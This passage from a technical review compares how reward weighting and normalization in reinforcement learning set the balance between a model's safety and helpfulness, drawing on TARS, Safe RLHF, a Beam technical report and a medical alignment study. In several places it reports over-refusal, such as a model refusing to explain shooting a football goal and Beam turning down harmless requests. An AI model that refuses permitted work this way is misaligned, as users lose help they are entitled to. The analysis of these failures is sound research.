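where $f_s$ and $f_h$ are the heights of the two curves at $u$. The ratio $f_s/f_h$ is $e^{3u-4.5}$, so the best threshold is

$$u^* = 1.5 + \frac{1}{3}\log\frac{w_h\,\Delta_h}{w_s\,\Delta_s}$$

| Weight of helpfulness to safety | Threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:1 | 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1:1 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
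| 1:20 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 31% |

In the running example, the prompt shares are equal and the spreads are in a ratio of 20 to 1. If $\Delta_h$ and $\Delta_s$ are also in that ratio, the example falls in the first row.

The weights determine where a policy falls on a curve of possible error rates, called a *frontier*. Changing them can't lower both error rates at once, which takes a policy that is better at telling the two kinds of request apart. If the means were 4 apart instead of 3, equal weights would give error rates of 2.3% each. Real policies don't apply a single threshold, but distinguishing movement along the frontier from movement of the frontier itself helps in interpreting experiments. A change of scale alone should mostly move a model along its frontier, while a change in the prompts, the quality of a source or the size of the model may move the frontier.

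### Varying the share of harmful prompts

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, routed prompts much as in the running example. Their method, TARS, trains a model to reason about a request before answering it. They lightly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 3,600 examples of reasoning about harmful prompts, then ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts with eight responses to each.

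For harmful prompts, the Moderation API rated each answer from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm, such as harassment and violence. If $s$ is the highest of these ratings, the reward was

$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & s < 0.1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For all other prompts, a general preference model called GRM scored the answer, and a sigmoid mapped the score to a value between 0 and 1. A response whose reasoning was not in the required format got zero in either case.

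The two rewards had the same range but different spreads. GRM rewards on the harmless prompts already averaged 0.91 before reinforcement learning. The sigmoid's slope there is about 0.08, so an answer one point better on GRM's own scale gained only about 0.08 in reward. On a harmful prompt, replacing an answer rated 0.9 for harm with a safe one raised the reward from 0.1 to 1. With raw scores, safety would have influenced training more wherever the policy still gave some dangerous answers, which is the reverse of the running example.

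Kim and colleagues say they used GRPO and describe no change to its advantages, so their code presumably divided each group's scores by their standard deviation. That would cancel the difference in scale on every prompt with unequal scores. Because of the cut-off at 0.1, all eight answers to a harmful prompt tie at 1 when they are clearly safe, so GRPO doesn't magnify trivial differences between refusals. However, safety loses weight as the policy improves and more groups tie.

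The researchers trained separate models on prompt mixtures that were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% harmful. If every prompt counted equally, the weight of safety relative to helpfulness would range from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold change. They measured safety on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful behaviours, under four automated attacks designed to get around a model's training, and refusals on harmless XSTest prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

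As the share of harmful prompts rose, the models became safer, refused more harmless requests and produced shorter reasoning. Changing a source's share of prompts has the same effect on the average gradient as changing its reward scale, so this is close to a test of scale with the two routed sources held fixed. The test is inexact because the variety of the training data also changed, with 200 different harmful prompts in the 10% mixture and 1,800 in the 90% mixture.

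In an early run with no helpfulness reward, the model was trained only on harmful prompts. It soon earned nearly the maximum reward, and its responses became much shorter. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it declined and offered to talk about the sport instead.

#### Split rewards against one reward for all

Kim and colleagues also tried GRM as the only reward source, both on harmful prompts alone and on an even mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. They plotted the results without giving exact rates. The frontiers lay close together, and the mixed-prompt version produced what they call a shifted but equivalent curve. Split rewards covered a wider range, including safer models that refused more.

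This is weaker support for routing than the paper's summary suggests. Splitting the rewards gave the developers more choice in how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, but it did not clearly improve the best trade-offs available. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reward scale, because it replaces one reward source with another. If GRPO cancelled the difference in units, the difference in results came from how the two sources rank responses.

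Other changes did move the frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding harmless prompts that sound harmful, taken from OR-Bench, reduced refusals without making the models less safe. Models that reasoned did better than models trained on the same prompts and rewards without reasoning. The learning rate of the initial fine-tuning also made a difference. A researcher who changed the normalization and the prompts together could easily credit the wrong one for the result.

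### A fixed 5% share

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a much larger model with open weights and 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active at a time. The company trained two specialist models from the same checkpoint, one for coding and other long tasks and one, the alignment teacher, for safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness. It then used distillation to train one model to imitate both.

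The alignment teacher's reinforcement learning mixed many kinds of task, and safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5%. The safety tasks included five harmful requests for every harmless one. If the weight refers to the number of prompts, harmful requests made up about 4.2% of the mixture and the harmless requests in the safety set about 0.8%.

A judge model labels each response to a safety task as an answer, a refusal or a pivot, which redirects the user to something safe. Only an answer passes on a harmless request, while a refusal or a pivot passes on a harmful one. The judge also receives the hidden intent when a request is disguised and the unsafe action when a task involves tools. Before reinforcement learning, the developers dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably, which would have left fewer groups of responses with tied rewards.

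In every round of development, Reflection AI saw reinforcement learning make the model better at refusing harmful requests and worse at answering harmless ones. Distillation then partly reversed both changes. For the final version, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and then fell by 4.4%, while compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5% and then rose by 9.9%, all in relative terms. If each change is measured from the stage before, working back from the released model's scores gives roughly the following history.

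| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 86% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| Released model | 88.9% | 81.5% |

The movement during reinforcement learning fits the prediction, since the safety tasks rewarded refusal five times as often as they rewarded an answer. But the report includes no run with a different ratio or weight, so the cause could also be the judge, the other tasks in the mixture or the choice of prompts. The reversal during distillation might come from the coding specialist, which had no comparable safety training, though the report doesn't test this either. A task's nominal share of the mixture is a poor measure of its influence, since harmless compliance fell by about nine points when the safety tasks made up only 5%.

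#### Predicting how fast a behaviour spreads

The same report contains a test of whether spread governs learning. Suppose a behaviour, such as refusing, appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the responses to a prompt, and its average reward is $g$ within-prompt standard deviations higher than that of the alternatives. After GRPO's normalization, the behaviour's average advantage is $g(1-\pi)$ and the alternatives' is $-g\pi$. Each response pushes the policy in proportion to its advantage, so the total pushes are $g\pi(1-\pi)$ and $-g\pi(1-\pi)$. The log-odds of the behaviour, $L$, therefore change at the rate

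$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training set-up. For the same $g$, a behaviour that appears in 2% of responses changes about 13 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them. Applied to the reward itself, the argument gives a growth rate of $\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$, where $\sigma_R$ is the within-prompt spread.

Reflection AI fitted $\kappa\eta$ on a single run and used it to predict the gain in each reward component across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best score among several attempts. This supports using within-prompt spread to measure how much a model can learn from a source. However, each reward keeps its own units in these predictions, so they don't show how changing the scale of one reward affects another.

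#### Spillover and model size

Prompt categories can interfere with each other because habits that a reward source encourages in one category can spread to prompts it never scores. Some of Beam's tool-use tasks required the model to ask users for missing information, and after training on them it began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. The developers added two graders that multiplied the helpfulness reward by a penalty, one for unnecessary content and one for withheld content, such as unwarranted refusals. They set the penalties according to how often each grader agreed with human labels, and the needless questions became less common.

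Increasing model size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and training recipe, also changed the balance: refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.7%, in relative terms, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. The reward scales were the same for both models. Weights that suit a small test model may therefore give a different balance in the full-sized one.

### A weight that follows the violation

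The work on adaptive weights goes back to Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*. They replaced the question of how much safety is worth with a limit on the average harm. A reward model $R$ scores helpfulness and a cost model $C$ scores harm, and both score every response, so there is no routing. Training solves

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

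where $J_R$ is the average reward and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. To solve it, they turn the limit into a penalty with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The code updates the policy and the multiplier in turn. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $J_C$, so the multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls, possibly to zero, once the policy meets the limit.

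This takes care of scale in a way that no fixed weight can. At the solution, if the limit is binding, the two gradients balance:

$$\nabla J_R = \lambda^* \nabla J_C$$

Multiplying every cost and the limit $d$ by 10 doesn't change which policies are allowed. The balance then holds with $\lambda^*/10$, so the final policy is the same, but training takes a different path to it. The violation is 10 times as large, so $\lambda$ moves 10 times as fast, and each unit of $\lambda$ counts for 10 times as much. In the original units, the weight on safety therefore adjusts 100 times as fast, which could make training oscillate.

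The zero point, on the other hand, becomes critical. Adding 1 to every cost makes the limit stricter, and comparisons between responses leave the zero point undetermined. Dai and colleagues fixed it by adding a term to the cost model's loss for each response:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y)\, C(x,y)\big), \qquad s(y) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if annotators call } y \text{ harmful} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

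This pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. In the three rounds of training, the sign of the cost matched the annotators' label for 85% to 96% of responses. Using the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost improved harmlessness much less.

A limit on the average cost still allows individual responses to exceed it. For example, nine bland responses with a cost of −3 each and one terrible response with a cost of 20 average −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero. The researchers originally aimed to keep the cost of every response below zero, but judged that too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

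#### Comparison with fixed weights

To test the multiplier, Dai and colleagues also trained with the fixed combination $R - \nu C$, using values of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 for $\nu$. This sweep isolates the effect of relative scale, because the data and both models stayed the same while the scale of one model changed by a factor of up to 10,000. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but the adaptive method beat them on both helpfulness and harmlessness, judged by win rates against the starting model, Alpaca-7B.

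A large $\nu$ also makes the whole reward larger, which weakens a fixed KL penalty unless the code rescales the total. It also isn't obvious why an adaptive weight should beat every fixed one. If training converged, a run with $\nu$ fixed at the final value of the multiplier $\lambda$ would satisfy the same balance of gradients. The advantage may come from the path that training took, or from a good fixed value missing from the sweep, for instance one between 2 and 5. A run with $\nu$ fixed at that final value would help distinguish these explanations.

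Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' own test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators rated the final model as considerably more helpful. Each round added new prompts and annotations, and from the second round on the researchers attacked the model to find its weaknesses, so these results don't isolate the effect of the multiplier. The evaluation didn't count refusals of harmless requests separately, although such refusals would presumably lower the helpfulness ratings.

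### Frozen statistics with adaptive weights

In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined a moving weight with the frozen normalization described earlier. They trained a model to answer medical questions, with rewards for honesty, usefulness, adherence to clinical guidelines and correct formatting. Some rewards were 0-or-1 rules and others were unbounded reward-model scores. The code added them up for each response and gave the total to GRPO, so the scale mismatch was within each response rather than between routed prompts.

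They froze a separate mean and standard deviation for each reward and clipped the normalized scores, for example at ±5. They then compared two ways of setting the reward weights. The simpler one, ECCO, is meant to make every reward contribute equally. It calculates each reward's contribution as its weight times its batch average, divided by the sum of these products over all rewards, and lowers the weight of any reward that contributes more than an equal share.

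ECCO's weights oscillated, and between steps 200 and 400 the model nearly stopped using its image search tool while its honesty scores dropped sharply. Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute this instability to easy objectives such as formatting, which improve quickly, lose their weight and are then forgotten. Judging from the formula, another possible cause is that frozen normalization puts each reward's starting average near zero, so the contributions are ratios of tiny numbers. For example, averages of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03 with equal weights give contributions of 50%, −25% and 75%. Balancing averages is also the wrong approach because GRPO subtracts the average, so the gradient depends on each reward's spread instead.

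The second method, TADW, multiplies a base weight by three factors:

$$\lambda_k \propto e^{\alpha \max(0,\; T_k - \bar s_k)} \cdot e^{\beta \max(0,\; 0.5 - \bar p_k)} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} |C_{kj}|}$$

The first factor raises the weight of a reward whose average score $\bar s_k$ is below its target $T_k$. The second raises it when the average probability of a good response, $\bar p_k$, is below one half. This factor resembles the multiplier in *Safe RLHF* but does not depend on past violations. The third lowers the weight of rewards that correlate with others, where $C_{kj}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $j$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, a reward one unit below its target, with $\bar p_k = 0.3$ and correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 with other rewards, has its weight multiplied by $2.72 \times 1.49 \times 0.5 = 2.0$.

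The third factor halves the weight of two identical rewards so that they don't count twice. But it ignores the sign of the correlation, so a safety reward and a helpfulness reward with a correlation of −0.9 would each be cut to 53% of their weight, just as two redundant rewards with a correlation of +0.9 would be.

Senior physicians compared answers to 100 difficult questions without knowing which model wrote them.

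| Training | Preferred to ECCO | ECCO preferred | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCO | – | – | 21 |
| ECCO with instruction fine-tuning | 36 | 18 | 13 |
| TADW | 32 | 15 | 9 |

TADW made 9 severe errors and ECCO made 13, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all the severe errors in the table concerned correctness or completeness, and the evaluation didn't measure unnecessary refusals.

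The researchers then removed one factor at a time and plotted the training curves. Without the first factor, the weights stayed low and the honesty score fell steadily instead of rising. Without the second, training became more erratic and the answers became less practical late in the run. Without the third, the weights grew larger but honesty improved more slowly. All these runs used the frozen normalization, as did ECCO, so they provide some evidence about the weights but don't show what the normalization contributed.

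### The comparison that would isolate normalization

None of these experiments or the earlier ones changes only the normalization while keeping the safety and helpfulness sources fixed. Llama 2 used whitening but has no published run without it, and the log-sigmoid transform changed the shape of the rewards as well as their scale. Mu and colleagues increased rule weights tenfold, but in a setup that added rule scores to a reward model's scores. Their result and the two sweeps in *Safe RLHF* and TARS make it reasonable to believe that relative weight shifts the balance between the two mistakes. How far a switch from, say, pooled whitening to per-category normalization would shift that balance can still only be calculated.

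The same normalization can make a model more cautious or less, depending on the rewards. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation strengthens safety in the running example, but with the rewards in TARS it would probably weaken safety at the start of training, because the sigmoid had already compressed the helpfulness scores.

A direct test would use the same starting model, prompts and reward sources for each normalization method, adjust the learning rate so that updates were of similar size, and repeat each method with several explicit weights. If the methods produced the same frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness, normalization would only be an indirect way of choosing weights. Different frontiers would mean that its other effects, such as magnifying near-ties, also matter.

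Such a test needs a fair number of prompts. With 400 harmful requests and an error rate of 5%, the standard error for each model is 1.1 percentage points, so two models would have to differ by about 3 points before the difference could be distinguished from sampling noise. Variation between training runs would add further uncertainty.

### Whether the two objectives really conflict

Rescaling can settle a disagreement between two reward sources, but it can't remove one. Suppose two responses differ by $\Delta_h$ in helpfulness score and $\Delta_s$ in safety score. With positive weights, the difference in total reward is

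$$\lambda_h \Delta_h + \lambda_s \Delta_s$$

When responses are ranked by a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety scores, a response that scores higher on both wins whatever the weights are. If each response is better on one score, the weights decide which wins. For example, a dangerous answer that leads by 3 points on helpfulness and trails by 6 on safety wins only when the helpfulness weight is more than twice the safety weight.

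Some of this conflict follows from how developers define the labels. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Annotators who judge only helpfulness should prefer the detailed answer, and those who judge only harmlessness should prefer the refusal. Agreement was higher when annotators judged the two separately (69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). When the researchers trained a model on the overall preferences, it became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels.

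Routing avoids this conflict because the helpfulness model never scores the request about serial killers, so its preference for the detailed answer has no effect. The two objectives can still interfere through the shared parameters, as when a model that has learned to refuse also refuses to discuss football.

Recent evidence suggests that outright conflict is less common than the serial-killer example implies. When Kim and colleagues used GRM, a general preference model, to score harmful prompts, the results lay near the same frontier as those with a dedicated safety score. That would not have happened if GRM strongly favoured dangerous answers. Reflection AI had people rate conversations on nine qualities, including safety, correctness and tone, and found one dominant factor that had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference. This suggests that the qualities mostly rise and fall together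 in ordinary conversations. However, annotators could mark safety as not applicable, so the finding provides little evidence about the requests where a conflict is most likely.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* starts from the opposite assumption, that people's objectives often conflict and can't naturally be combined into one number. Its method maximizes one objective while keeping the others above minimum levels. It learns directly from pairwise preferences, so there are no separate scores to put on a common scale, but the developer still has to choose the minimum levels. The method assumes that objectives conflict and does not measure the conflict.

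A developer could directly measure how often the two reward sources disagree by sampling pairs of responses to the same prompts, scoring them with both sources and counting the pairs that the sources rank differently. Rescaling either source's scores with a strictly increasing function would not change this count, because it preserves their order. Grouping the pairs by prompt category would also indicate which disagreements routing already avoids. The larger Beam model's lower refusal rate suggests that much of the remaining trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from mistaking harmless requests for harmful ones, which a more capable model does less often.
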